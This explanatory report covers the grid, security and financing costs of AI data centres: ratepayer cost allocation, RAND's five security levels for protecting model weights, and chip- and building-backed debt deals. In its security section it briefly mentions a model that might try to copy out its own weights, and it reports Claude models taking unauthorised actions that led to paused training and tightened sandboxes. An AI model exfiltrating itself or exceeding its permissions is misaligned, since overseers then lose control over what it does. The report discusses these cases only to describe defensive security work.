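In a detailed study, the consultancy Brattle Group and ESIG ran a similar test, adding a 500 MW customer to a 3 GW utility area under varying conditions in four American power markets. Other customers' rates fell by about 6% in the best case and rose by about 9% in the worst, as two of the researchers explained in Volts' *The truth about data centers and electricity prices*. Much depended on whether the grid had spare capacity and whether the customer arrived as promised.

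Past records look more favourable to data centres than forecasts do. E3 found no sign that households in Virginia had subsidised data centres, but its *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) says that research gaps remain and that the risk of such subsidies "is not absent".

These findings are consistent with the rise in PJM bills, because a utility can divide the cost of its lines fairly between its customers while the price of capacity goes up for all of them. The older evidence also comes from a time when the grid had more spare capacity. PJM's last two capacity auctions were the first to leave the whole region short of supply.

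### Making large users pay

The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (March 2026) calls on AI companies to "build, bring, or buy" all the energy their data centres need. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed it, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chairman Guthrie, Chairman Latta, and Rep. Evans on the Introduction*. Critics soon pointed out that a voluntary promise is hard to enforce, for example in Brookings' *The pledge to protect ratepayers from AI data center costs needs enforcement*.

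Several states and grid operators have written stricter terms for large customers into their tariffs, the published rates and conditions for service. In Virginia, such customers must pay for at least 85% of the transmission and distribution capacity in their contracts, whether or not they use it, Quartz reports. Pennsylvania's model tariff covers customers of 50 MW or more and sets a minimum term of five years after the site has reached full size. These customers must pay for any upgrade that the utility would not have needed without them, even if others benefit, though K&L Gates' *Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission Adopts Model Interconnection Tariff For Large Load Customers* (2026) notes an exception for upgrades that the utility had already planned.

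The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in part of the central United States, proposes to cap shared upgrade costs at $25 million per connection. If a 1 GW site needed $200 million of new lines, its owner would pay the other $175 million over up to 40 years, according to Holland & Knight.

AI companies can afford such terms, since $500 million for lines and $2.5 billion for a gas plant would add only 8% to the purchase price of a gigawatt of computing capacity. Their support for the pledge is therefore less generous than it looks, especially if paying in full gets them connected to the grid sooner.

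PJM's backstop purchase shows how hard it is to work out who owes what. PJM first proposed to divide the cost among its local utility areas. In September 2026 FERC suspended the plan for five months, partly because PJM's measure of growth might miss large customers already included in its basic forecast, in which case households could have paid for some of the data centres' supply. The National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM’s Reliability Backstop Auction* lists the other objections. The Energy Department backed FERC in a filing that was apparently its first of the kind in at least five years, according to Howland's *DOE Presses PJM On Ratepayer Protections From Large Load Costs* (2026). In October FERC also rejected PJM's "bring your own capacity" rules for large users, on the grounds that the related plan to cut off their power in emergencies would intrude on the states' authority over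 retail rates, according to T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers ‘Maximum Gen Alert’*.

Congress has since turned part of the pledge into law. Under the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which President Trump signed on 3 December 2026, utilities can't pass the added retail cost of serving a data centre on to other customers. The owner stays liable for that cost even after leaving early.

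The added cost is whatever the utility would have avoided by not serving the site, and PJ Media's *Trump Signed the Permitting Law* (2026) predicts that the dispute will be over how to calculate it. If a utility replaces a worn-out transformer with a larger one, for example, regulators have to decide how much of the price to attribute to the data centre. FERC has 90 days to propose its rules for interstate lines and another year to finish them, according to Camacho and Tamborrino's *Congress notched the permitting reform win* (2026), so the final rules may not be issued until March 2028.

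## Security for model weights and sites

Owners of AI sites also have to pay to keep intruders out, and they most need to protect model weights, the numbers that training adjusts until a model works. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, which fit on a few portable drives. Anyone who copies them gets the result of a training run that may have cost $500 million, can remove the developer's safeguards, and needs only enough chips to run the model.

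The chips, buildings and power supply need protection too, mainly from sabotage. Li (2026), in *Turning industrial safety buffers into AI inference sites*, describes a military attack on data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026 as the first confirmed attack on such sites. In its stock-market prospectus, Anthropic named foreign states, its own staff and job applicants with false identities among the people who might break in, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, also treat the models themselves as a possible threat, since a model with access to company systems might try to copy its own weights out.

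### The five security levels

Most discussion of the subject uses a scale from the research organisation RAND. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) draws on interviews with 32 experts, including government officials and security staff at AI companies. It lists 38 ways to get at a model's weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. The experts scored the feasibility of each from 1 to 5 for five classes of attacker. Each security level (SL) is meant to stop one class of attacker, and a protective measure is added at the lowest level where the attack it blocks becomes feasible.

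| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls, multifactor login, a reputable cloud provider |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Weights only on servers, logs of all sensitive access, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and disloyal employees | Narrow software interfaces to the weights, approval by several people, an insider-threat programme |
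| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption of weights during use, vetting of investors |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, very few trusted suppliers |

The levels are cumulative. RAND gives no prices but finds that cost and effort rise significantly with each level. A rough guide to how fast they rise is the number of independent security layers, which goes from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve.

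Limits on how fast data can leave a site are meant to protect model weights even after a break-in. Suppose a model takes up 2 terabytes and the only cable leaving its servers carries 1 megabyte a second. A thief who controls those servers would need at least 23 days to send the weights out, which gives the company time to notice. The same cable can carry roughly 250,000 tokens of text a second to customers. But a large site sells far more text than that, so it needs a faster connection, which would also speed up a theft. This may be why RAND's experts disagreed about these limits. Some thought them extremely useful and nearly free, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to ordinary use.

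They disagreed even more about the top of the scale. Some thought SL3 would hold off any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most determined states. There was little dispute about the lower levels, but Thiergart (2025) informally estimated in *Security* that in May 2025 most laboratories were still only somewhere between finishing SL2 and reaching SL3. She co-leads the SL5 Task Force, an industry group that wants laboratories to be able to reach the highest level by 2028 or 2029.

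### What the highest level would require

The task force's draft standard assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. To resist such an attacker, Thiergart and colleagues would put every computer with a path to the weights inside rooms that meet ICD 705, the American intelligence agencies' construction standard for rooms where secrets are handled. These rooms have unbroken walls, floors and ceilings, radio shielding, and pairs of interlocking doors. Wireless devices are banned, and nobody may enter alone. A notice from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which housed the Summit supercomputer, describes plans for a computing building of about 329,000 square feet that meets the same standard, so builders can apply it to data halls as well as offices.

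The restrictions on work would probably cost more than the physical barriers. Only code that has passed testing could run next to the weights, so researchers could no longer experiment on them freely. Each set of servers holding weights would have to fit in one facility, and any transfer above the data limit would travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues concede that training across several sites may become infeasible, because chips in a training run constantly exchange results. A company would then have to find all the power for its largest run in one place.

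Staff would also work more slowly. Thiergart considers government clearance too slow for the industry, and many technical staff are not American citizens. She also expects the usual compartments, in which each person knows only part of the work, to reduce productivity by a prohibitive amount, though she did not estimate the loss.

A site that only runs finished models is much easier to secure than one that trains them. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that builders could construct an SL5 site of this type now with proven technology, if its users accept fixed software, limited connections and restricted access. RAND recommends such sites for national security and emergency response, but companies could not use them to train new models.

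In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes starting with small sites of that sort and then building full-scale secure facilities with government support, at a cost of "tens of billions". This is the closest thing to a published price for SL5, but it is little help in estimating how much the security itself costs, because a gigawatt site costs tens of billions even with ordinary protection.

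### Why protection gets more expensive

The most obvious reason security costs keep rising is that the models being protected keep growing in value. A thief who copied Grok 4 would have saved more than twelve times as much in training costs as one who copied GPT-4. A model that could do AI research would be worth even more, and rival states would have a strong motive to steal or sabotage it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* also argues that the threat grows as models become more capable.

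Attackers are also getting better, partly because of AI. By May 2025, someone had used OpenAI's o3 model to find a previously unknown flaw in the core of the Linux operating system, a task Thiergart had considered a high bar. RAND warns against judging a system's security by the cost of breaking into it from scratch, because states can reuse the tools they develop, which makes later break-ins much less expensive than the first.

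Adding security late also raises costs. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* describes early measures as simpler, cheaper and sometimes the only option. The trade body Security Industry Association (2025) gives examples of late planning, such as cameras meant to recognise faces but mounted 18 feet up, and cable routes in the wrong place. Radio shielding would be far harder to add late, since it has to enclose the whole room and every pipe and cable that enters it. Chips with the necessary security features take years to develop.

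Retrofitting can also interrupt a site's work. Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that opening a year late costs a 100-megawatt American site more than $500 million over its life. If closing a running site costs about as much as delaying a new one, and the loss is proportional to the site's size and the length of the closure, closing a gigawatt site for six weeks would cost about $600 million.

Builders don't yet have a settled security standard to plan for. The US standards agency NIST published the first draft of *AI Data Center Security Analysis* in July 2026, and the SL5 standard is still at version 0.1. The scope of protection may also widen. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five-level approach to research methods, which employees still know after they leave.

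Companies also have reasons to postpone spending on security, even though delay increases the eventual cost. Nevo argues that they bear only part of the harm from a theft and that a company that invests alone falls behind its rivals. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, likewise call for public funding of measures that no single company can justify commercially. Several of them work for a firm that sells security testing to AI companies, a conflict of interest they disclose, but their argument doesn't depend on that interest.

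### Security as a cause of delay

In the clearest public case of security slowing a frontier model, Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. (Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of a training run.) Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced the delay on 30 November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The company wanted to make the weights more secure and improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Amodei said no incident prompted the decision. The delay will last longer if the company is not satisfied by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

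Security seems to have been the main reason for a delay of more than a month in Anthropic's frontier training. The company's prospectus, filed in October, disclosed the delay and attributed it to safeguards against theft of the weights, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders can't check the delay because they never saw the original schedule. But the article accepts that the schedule changed, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

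The direct cost is probably modest. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends about $4.6 billion on computing in six weeks. If it had reserved a tenth of that for the new run and left the chips idle, it would have wasted about $460 million, but it could use most of them for other research or for customers. The lost time matters more. Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. Investors were not alarmed, and the shares closed almost 16% higher that day, although Tech Trenches points out index funds had to buy the stock at the same time.

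Anthropic had already slowed some work earlier in 2026, after its Claude models took unauthorised actions. It paused some training environments while it added real-time monitoring and strengthened the sandboxes, the closed systems in which models run during tests. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, and product teams stopped developing new features, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Even at $1 million each, those engineers would cost $150 million a year, less than the company spends on computing in two days. The features they would otherwise have built may be worth much more.

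### How much of a $38 billion site?

No AI company is known to have published what it spends to protect its weights or sites. In 2021 Microsoft promised to spend $20 billion on security over five years and Google $10 billion, but those sums include security for the products they sell as well as for their own buildings. Any estimate of the likely cost of securing a gigawatt site therefore has to rely on comparisons.

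Nuclear weapons sites are a useful upper reference for the cost of guarding a site. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American arsenal, spends roughly $1 billion a year on physical security at eight main sites, or about $125 million each. The same amount would be 1.5% of the $8.5 billion that a gigawatt of IT power costs each year. But heavy spending doesn't guarantee safety. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters cut through the fences at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee and reached the building that stores its highly enriched uranium.

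The extra cost of secure construction is harder to estimate. Most secure government facilities are offices, so their price per square foot is a poor guide to the cost of a data hall, where the structure is a small part of the total. Structure and architecture make up about 9% of the cost of a liquid-cooled building, so doubling their price would add about $1.1 billion.

Monitoring takes computing power as well as staff. *Will Anthropic slow down* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring of its models adds about 20% to the computing used by the workloads it covers, not to the company's total. The table assumes that a third of a site's computing needs such monitoring and that shielded enclosures cost $100,000 for each of about 7,700 Blackwell racks, but both assumptions are guesses.

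| Measure | Added cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Guarding at the nuclear average | $125 million a year | 1.5% of yearly cost |
| Structure at twice the price | $1.1 billion once | 3% of purchase price |
| Shielded racks | $0.8 billion once | 2% of purchase price |
| Monitoring a third of the computing | $570 million a year | 7% of yearly cost |

The guards, structure and racks cost about $450 million a year when spread over the life of the equipment, or 5% of the site's yearly cost. Monitoring raises the total to about 12%. Special chips, staff vetting and slower research would add to this. Even if the physical measures cost twice as much, they would add less to the price of a gigawatt than the move from Blackwell to Rubin did. Some security expenses, such as testing by expert hackers, barely depend on a site's size, so security could make up a smaller share of the cost of larger sites even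 as its cost in dollars rises.

### Olympic security budgets

The Olympic Games have a longer record of rising security costs. The Wall Street Journal put the security bill at about $180 million for Sydney 2000 and $1.5 billion for Athens 2004. Between those Games, the attacks of 11 September 2001 changed what governments considered adequate protection. France's Court of Audit put the public cost of security for Paris 2024 at about €1.4 billion. The Athens and Paris totals count different items but are close, so most of the increase since Sydney had happened by 2004.

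Security budgets for two other Games rose far above the first estimates. Vancouver's bid for the 2010 Winter Games allowed C$175 million for security, and a year before the opening the Canadian government budgeted C$900 million. For London 2012, Britain's National Audit Office found that the cost of guarding the venues had risen from £282 million to £553 million. The early estimate assumed 10,000 guards, and detailed planning raised the number to 23,700. The cost per guard fell by about 17%, so the whole increase came from needing more guards. The contractor, G4S, then failed to recruit enough people, and the government sent in thousands of extra troops.

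A proven theft of a frontier model, or another attack on a data centre, could suddenly raise the cost of AI security in the same way. Current protection would look inadequate, and sites already under construction would need changes. A developer that budgets for security before working out what a site needs will probably budget too little, as London did.

Data centres don't need guards to the same degree as the Olympics. The Games open dozens of venues to millions of spectators for a few weeks, whereas a data centre is a fenced site with few visitors, and its owner can spread the cost of protecting it over many years. Olympic organisers also can't move the opening ceremony, so when security falls behind they have to pay for more people or call in the army. An AI company can wait, as Anthropic did, and lose time instead of spending more on security.

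## How the projects are paid for

A company has to pay for nearly all of a site before the site earns anything. Until 2024 the hyperscalers paid almost entirely with cash from their existing businesses. Their spending on sites has since outgrown that cash, and AI developers such as Anthropic never had enough of their own, so lenders and shareholders now supply a growing share of the money.

### The hyperscalers' own cash

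The five hyperscalers' capital spending has been growing faster than the cash available to pay for it. Epoch AI took both figures from the companies' quarterly filings and fitted a steady growth rate to each, from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Combined operating cash flow, the money a business brings in before any investment, grew about 23% a year, while capex, the cash paid for property and equipment, grew about 70%.

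With capex growing 70% a year and cash flow 23%, the ratio of capex to cash flow rises 38% a year (1.70 ÷ 1.23 = 1.38). At that rate, a company that spends half its cash flow on capex will be spending all of it a little over two years later. If these trends continue, the five companies' combined capex would exceed their combined cash flow from around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle's capex had already passed its cash flow by the time of the analysis, and Amazon's was about to. Alphabet's would do so in early 2027, Meta's in late 2027 and Microsoft's in the third quarter of 2028.

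The combined date is approximate. Starting the cash-flow trend up to five quarters earlier moves it to between the second and fourth quarters of 2026, and adjusting for seasonal swings delays it by about a quarter, because Amazon collects so much money at the end of the year. The trends also leave out what the new AI sites might earn and most of the cost of finance leases, under which a company uses equipment now and pays for it over several years. Microsoft relies on these leases more than the others do, so its date probably makes it look more self-sufficient than it is.

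Between January and September 2026, the five companies generated $542.9 billion in operating cash flow and spent $556.9 billion on capex, according to a Reuters analysis in Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026). Their free cash flow, the difference between the two, was negative $14 billion, compared with a surplus of $143.5 billion a year earlier. A Financial Times report summarised in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* gives quarterly figures for four of the companies, which show where the shortfall arose.

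| Company | Crossing on Epoch AI's trend | Capex, third quarter of 2026 | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | mid-2026 | $75.8 billion | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | first quarter of 2027 | over $50 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Meta | third quarter of 2027 | $35 billion | −$2.1 billion |
| Microsoft | third quarter of 2028 | $45.2 billion | +$18.6 billion |

These four companies spent about $26 billion more than they brought in during the quarter. All five had a combined deficit of $14 billion over nine months, so they must have had a surplus in the first half of the year. Alphabet's spending exceeded the money it brought in two quarters earlier than its trend implied, and Meta's did so a year earlier, though a single quarter can be unusual.

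None of the five companies is losing money. A company pays for a chip at once but deducts the price from its profit gradually, over the years it expects to use the chip. The companies have saved cash by cutting share buybacks to $13.6 billion in nine months, from $81.8 billion a year earlier. They still paid shareholders $50.6 billion in buybacks and dividends, so they needed about $65 billion from savings, borrowing or share sales.

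The hyperscalers have not cut their spending plans. Amazon expects to spend roughly $220 billion in 2026 and Alphabet up to $205 billion (Love and Soper, 2026, *Big tech's $750 billion AI bet faces strain with slowing core growth*). Meta expects to spend $125 billion to $145 billion. SpaceX, which owns xAI, plans to spend $88 billion in 2026 and $278 billion on data centres in 2027. The 2027 figure is more than any hyperscaler is spending in 2026.

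Capex also leaves out most of what the companies have promised to pay later. FactSet (2026), a financial data company, counts about $820 billion of lease commitments that do not yet appear as debts in the five hyperscalers' accounts, which is more than the group's capex for a year. Oracle has the largest commitments relative to its size, with leases of 15 to 19 years that total almost three times its planned capex for the coming year.

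### Bonds and new shares

The simplest way to raise money is a corporate bond. Large investors lend to the company without a claim on any particular building, and the company repays them from all its income. If a data centre proves useless, the company still owes the money, so its shareholders bear the loss unless it goes bankrupt. New debt equalled 9% of the five hyperscalers' capital spending in their 2024 financial years and 32% in the twelve months to mid-2026, according to FactSet. Their total debt is now about $700 billion.

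For four of them this is still a light burden, at most about one year's earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. Oracle is the exception because it borrows to build capacity for OpenAI. It raised $43 billion of debt in its last financial year, and in July 2026 S&P cut its credit rating to BBB−, the lowest investment grade.

A company that sells new shares never has to repay the buyers, but existing shareholders then own a smaller part of the business. In June 2026 Alphabet raised $84.75 billion this way, the largest share sale by any listed company. Only $44.75 billion was for general purposes such as AI capital spending. Most of the other $40 billion covers taxes due on employees' share awards, which Alphabet would otherwise have paid in cash.

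### Leases and private lenders

A hyperscaler can avoid raising money for a building by renting one, as Oracle does at Abilene. The developer borrows the construction money, and its lenders rely on the tenant's promise to pay rent for about 15 years. Under a triple-net lease, a common type of contract, the tenant also pays the property taxes, insurance and maintenance, so almost all the rent is available to repay the loan. If the tenant stops paying, the developer bears the first losses. The lenders can then take the building and look for another tenant, which may be difficult if the building was designed for one customer.

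The tenant's creditworthiness therefore largely determines who will lend and at what price. *Financing the Data Center Boom* (2026), a guide by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, explains that lenders treat a lease to a hyperscaler as solid security. If the tenant is a neocloud, they want a guarantee from a stronger company, or they lend only what the building would be worth to someone else.

Much of the money for leased buildings comes from private credit, meaning loans that investment funds and insurers negotiate directly with a borrower. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that hyperscalers' computing needs will take $2.9 trillion of investment between 2025 and 2028, and that more than half will come from outside those companies. About $800 billion would be private credit, $200 billion corporate bonds and $150 billion bonds that package the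 income from many loans or leases. Debt would cover about 40% of the total investment. Van Nieuwerburgh notes that it often covers 70% to 80% of the cost of buildings, because hyperscalers tend to use their own cash for the chips.

The borrower in such deals is usually a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a company set up for one transaction, which holds the asset, the lease and the debt. Lenders know which rent will repay them and what they can seize if it stops. They normally have no claim on the rest of the sponsor's business, and the sponsor's other creditors normally have no claim on the SPV. The debt also often stays out of the tenant's accounts.

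### Loans secured on chips

An SPV can own chips as well as buildings. In October 2025 xAI arranged about $20 billion through one, with $7.5 billion from shareholders and up to $12.5 billion from lenders, according to *Musk's xAI Reveals $20B AI Deal That Changes Everything* (TechRepublic, 2025). The SPV was to buy Nvidia chips and lease them to xAI for five years, with the chips as the only security. The investment firm Apollo later led a $3.5 billion loan for a similar SPV, which spent $5.4 billion on equipment for xAI's second data centre (Apollo, 2026).

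Chips are difficult to lend against because they lose value quickly. A lender is safe only if the remaining debt stays below the price the chips would fetch. The table compares the two amounts, assuming that the chips lose 28% of their value a year, the rate Cottier and colleagues used, and that the borrower repays the loan in equal parts over five years. The $3.5 billion loan equalled 65% of the purchase price. A loan of 93%, close to the proportion in SpaceX's latest deal, leaves the lender a much smaller margin.

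| Years after purchase | Value of the chips, % of price | Owed on a 65% loan | Owed on a 93% loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 52 | 74 |
| 2 | 52 | 39 | 56 |
| 3 | 37 | 26 | 37 |
| 4 | 27 | 13 | 19 |

A lender that advanced 65% could always recover its money by selling the chips, but one that advanced 93% could not recover all of it that way for most of the first three years, so it needs either a very reliable tenant or someone else's guarantee. The 28% may be too pessimistic during the current shortage, since FactSet finds that second-hand prices, like rents, are holding up. But lenders would most need to sell if demand for AI fell, which would also lower chip prices.

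### Anthropic's chips

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt connected with the plan. About $34.5 billion pays for Google's TPUs and $15.2 billion for the buildings, and each part has its own borrowers, lenders and guarantors.

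For the chips, Anthropic signed a five-year lease on more than 1 GW of TPU systems. The SPV, called AI XPV Platform, borrows money to buy the racks and rents them to Anthropic, whose payments cover the interest and repay the debt. If Anthropic defaults, the lenders have a claim on the racks. Broadcom, which designs the chips with Google and supplies them, has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses, an arrangement called a backstop. The lenders are divided into three groups, or tranches, with different rights.

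| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Main lenders | Broadcom's backstop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US Treasury bonds | Banks | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Investors in asset-backed debt | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | Investors willing to take more risk | No |

The vehicle repays A1 and A2 before B. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold. If the racks sell for $20 billion while the full $34.5 billion is outstanding, the A1 and A2 lenders receive all the proceeds, Broadcom pays them the remaining $10 billion they are owed, and the B lenders lose everything. If the racks sell for $32 billion, Broadcom pays nothing and the B lenders get $2 billion. Broadcom's liability is reportedly capped at $29 billion, so the A1 and A2 lenders would lose money only if the racks were almost worthless or Broadcom failed as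 well.

The gap between the rates on A2 and B puts a ceiling on what the backstop is worth to Anthropic:

$24 billion × (8.5% − 5.75%) = $0.66 billion a year

This is an upper limit because the A2 lenders are also repaid first, and they would have accepted less than 8.5% for that reason alone. The saving shrinks as Anthropic repays the debt. If the balance falls in equal quarterly steps over five years, the total saving is at most about $1.7 billion. According to The Paypers' *Apollo and Blackstone close USD 35 bln Anthropic chip deal*, the B lenders bought their notes at a discount of one or two cents on the dollar. Their true return is therefore slightly higher than 8.5%.

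Even the full $0.66 billion is under 2% of what Anthropic now spends on computing in a year. The backstop probably mattered more for how much Anthropic could borrow. Investors lent $4.5 billion on the security of Anthropic's credit and the racks alone, and almost seven times as much with Broadcom's backing.

### Anthropic's data centres

Five project companies each own one of the sites and lease it to Fluidstack, a neocloud that supplies the capacity to Anthropic. Google backs Fluidstack's rent. Institutional investors made the loans before construction began.

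| Site | Developer | IT power | Debt | Debt per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.20 billion | $8.5 million |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.73 billion | $8.4 million |
| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 MW | $1.30 billion | $7.7 million |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.25 billion | $13.3 million |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack | 430 MW | $5.70 billion | $13.3 million |
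| Total | | 1,428 MW | $15.18 billion | $10.6 million |

The average debt of $10.6 million per megawatt is close to the $12 million that Epoch AI allows for buildings, land and utility works, so lenders seem to be supplying most of the construction money. Debt at River Bend and Meridian Arc is higher than Epoch AI's whole allowance, perhaps because these sites are more expensive or because the loans also cover interest and reserves during construction. The three cheaper sites probably rely more on their developers' own money.

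Lake Mariner's loan shows how the parties divide the risk. TeraWulf, formerly a cryptocurrency miner, has promised to pay whatever it costs to finish the buildings. Fluidstack then rents them for ten years, with two five-year extension options. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a payment that goes towards the debt. In return, Google received the right to acquire TeraWulf shares.

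The Lake Mariner debt pays 7.75%, two percentage points more than the A2 tranche, even though a building lasts much longer than a chip and Google's credit is excellent. A likely reason is that Google's backstop takes effect only when the lease begins. Until then, the lenders depend on TeraWulf to complete the site. Cleary Gottlieb points out that delays can also give a tenant the right to cancel its lease, in which case the backstop would never take effect.

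Anthropic's case shows that lenders will put up very large sums for a young company when a supplier shares the risk. Epoch AI concludes from the case that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of AI computing. It considers the case a good test because investors arranged much of the money before Anthropic's revenue took off. That timing is doubtful for the chip financing, which made up more than two thirds of the total. It was announced in June 2026, and by May Anthropic's revenue was already running at more than $47 billion a year.

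### Meta's Hyperion and SpaceX's chips

Meta financed its Hyperion site in Louisiana through a special-purpose vehicle (SPV), though it could easily have borrowed the money itself. The investment firm Blue Owl bought 80% of the project for about $3 billion, and Meta kept 20%. Their joint venture, Beignet Investor, then sold $27 billion of bonds maturing in 2049, and the bond manager Pimco bought $18 billion of them, according to Mint's *Three AI megadeals are breaking new ground on Wall Street*. Debt makes up about 90% of the funding. The site's capacity is roughly 2 GW, so the debt comes to $13.5 million per megawatt, about the same as at Anthropic's two most expensive sites.

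Meta, the only tenant, has five consecutive four-year leases from 2029 to 2049 and can leave at the end of any of them. Lenders for a 20-year bond would not normally accept a tenant who can leave after four years, so Meta also promised to pay the difference if it leaves and a sale of the site raises less than a guaranteed minimum. The money would repay the bondholders first and then Blue Owl, with a modest profit. Alexey Teplukhin, a managing director at Blue Owl, described his firm's position as "a fixed-income risk with an equity-like return".

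Meta therefore keeps nearly all the risk of an unwanted data centre, although its accounts show neither the future rent nor the guarantee as a debt. S&P rated the bonds A+, one notch below Meta. Even so, they pay 6.58%, against about 5.5% on Meta's own bonds, and Van Nieuwerburgh estimates the extra interest at over $5 billion over the life of the debt. He thinks Meta accepts this because investors value it as a fast-growing software company and might value it less if its accounts looked like a utility's. Meta's motives may be more ordinary, since it had also just sold $30 billion of its own bonds.

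The largest chip financing so far is SpaceX's deal for about $44 billion, priced in November 2026, according to CNA's *Apollo, Goldman lead $44 billion SpaceX GPU debt financing*. A vehicle managed by Apollo will buy Nvidia's Vera Rubin hardware and lease it to SpaceX, with funds linked to BlackRock, Goldman Sachs and KKR among the main lenders. *SpaceX Anleihe* (2026), a German analysis for investors, puts the price of the hardware at $47.3 billion. At Bernstein's price of $9.1 million a rack, that would buy about 5,200 racks, which would need roughly 1.5 GW of facility power.

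The rent is 5% of each batch's cost plus interest on the unpaid balance. The leases last 5 to 5¼ years, so the 5% is presumably due every quarter, which would repay the whole cost in 20 payments. The largest part of the debt, $25.2 billion of senior notes, yields 8.259%, according to TechRadar's *SpaceX turns to Apollo and Goldman Sachs for record Nvidia GPU financing*.

Moody's rated the senior notes A3, one notch above the Baa1 it gave SpaceX, according to The Spokesman-Review's *SpaceX gets investment-grade ratings with stable outlook from top agencies*. Yet the notes pay 2.3 percentage points more than the average US investment-grade bond, which costs SpaceX about $0.6 billion a year at first. Many bond buyers are unfamiliar with debt secured on chips, and the notes depend on a single tenant. Davis Hebert, an analyst at the research firm CreditSights, thinks the arrangers set a generous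 rate to attract traditional investors.

| Financing | Debt | Interest rate | Security | Who loses if the tenant leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's chips | $34.5 billion | 5.75% on the largest part | TPU racks and lease | B lenders, then Broadcom |
| Anthropic's sites | $15.2 billion | 7.75% at Lake Mariner | Buildings and rent | Google, for part of the loss |
| Meta's Hyperion | $27 billion | 6.58% | Site and rent | Meta, through its guarantee |
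| SpaceX's chips | about $44 billion | 8.26% on the largest part | Nvidia racks and lease | Lenders |

SpaceX's senior rate is 2.5 percentage points above the rate on Anthropic's A2 tranche. Both groups of lenders are first in line for repayment and hold AI chips as security, but only Anthropic's have a supplier's guarantee. This suggests that the guarantee might be worth close to the ceiling of 2.75 points. The comparison is imperfect, though, because borrowing costs for AI companies rose between June and November, and the two tenants are very different businesses.

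### Suppliers who help their customers pay

Broadcom and Google both profit when Anthropic installs more TPUs, so they were willing to guarantee its payments. Other chip makers invest directly in their customers. Nvidia put nearly $2 billion into the $20 billion that xAI raised in 2025 to buy Nvidia chips. If even half of the $20 billion reached Nvidia, it would earn $7.5 billion in gross profit at a 75% margin, almost four times its investment. Meta has announced plans to issue $95 billion of securities with support from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, according to Finance.ua.

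A supplier that does this gets its sales revenue immediately but risks a loss years later if the customer can't pay. *Inside Broadcom's Bold Move to Boost Demand for Its Chips* (Campbell and Pau) describes Broadcom's part in the Anthropic deal as risky for that reason. The loss would probably come when the supplier's own chip sales are weak, because customers are most likely to default when demand for AI is low.

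These arrangements may soon become much larger. Broadcom wants its platform to support more than 20 GW for AI developers, including OpenAI, through 2028. If it guaranteed $29 billion for each gigawatt, the total would be $580 billion, although the first guarantees would already be shrinking as customers paid. In August 2026, Nvidia agreed with six investment firms, including Apollo, to raise more than $500 billion of outside money for Nvidia hardware (Apollo, 2026). At Bernstein's prices, that would buy enough Rubin racks to fill about 15 GW of data centres. The $500 billion is a target, and the firms have not yet lent it.

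### Borrowing in steps

Anthropic's chip lenders have committed $34.5 billion, which they release in about 16 stages as the racks arrive. The stages average about $2.2 billion each, and the lenders are due to release about $24 billion by summer 2027. Apollo (2026), which led the deal, calls this a "multi-year draw schedule".

Staged drawing lets a company expand a site in steps because each batch of chips has its own loan, security and income. The first racks can be earning money while builders are still working on the hall for the last ones. SpaceX's agreement has a separate lease for each batch of equipment, according to Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX Strikes $40B GPU Financing Deal With Apollo*. Lenders also benefit because they never have money outstanding for chips that don't exist yet, and Broadcom's liability grows only as fast as the equipment does.

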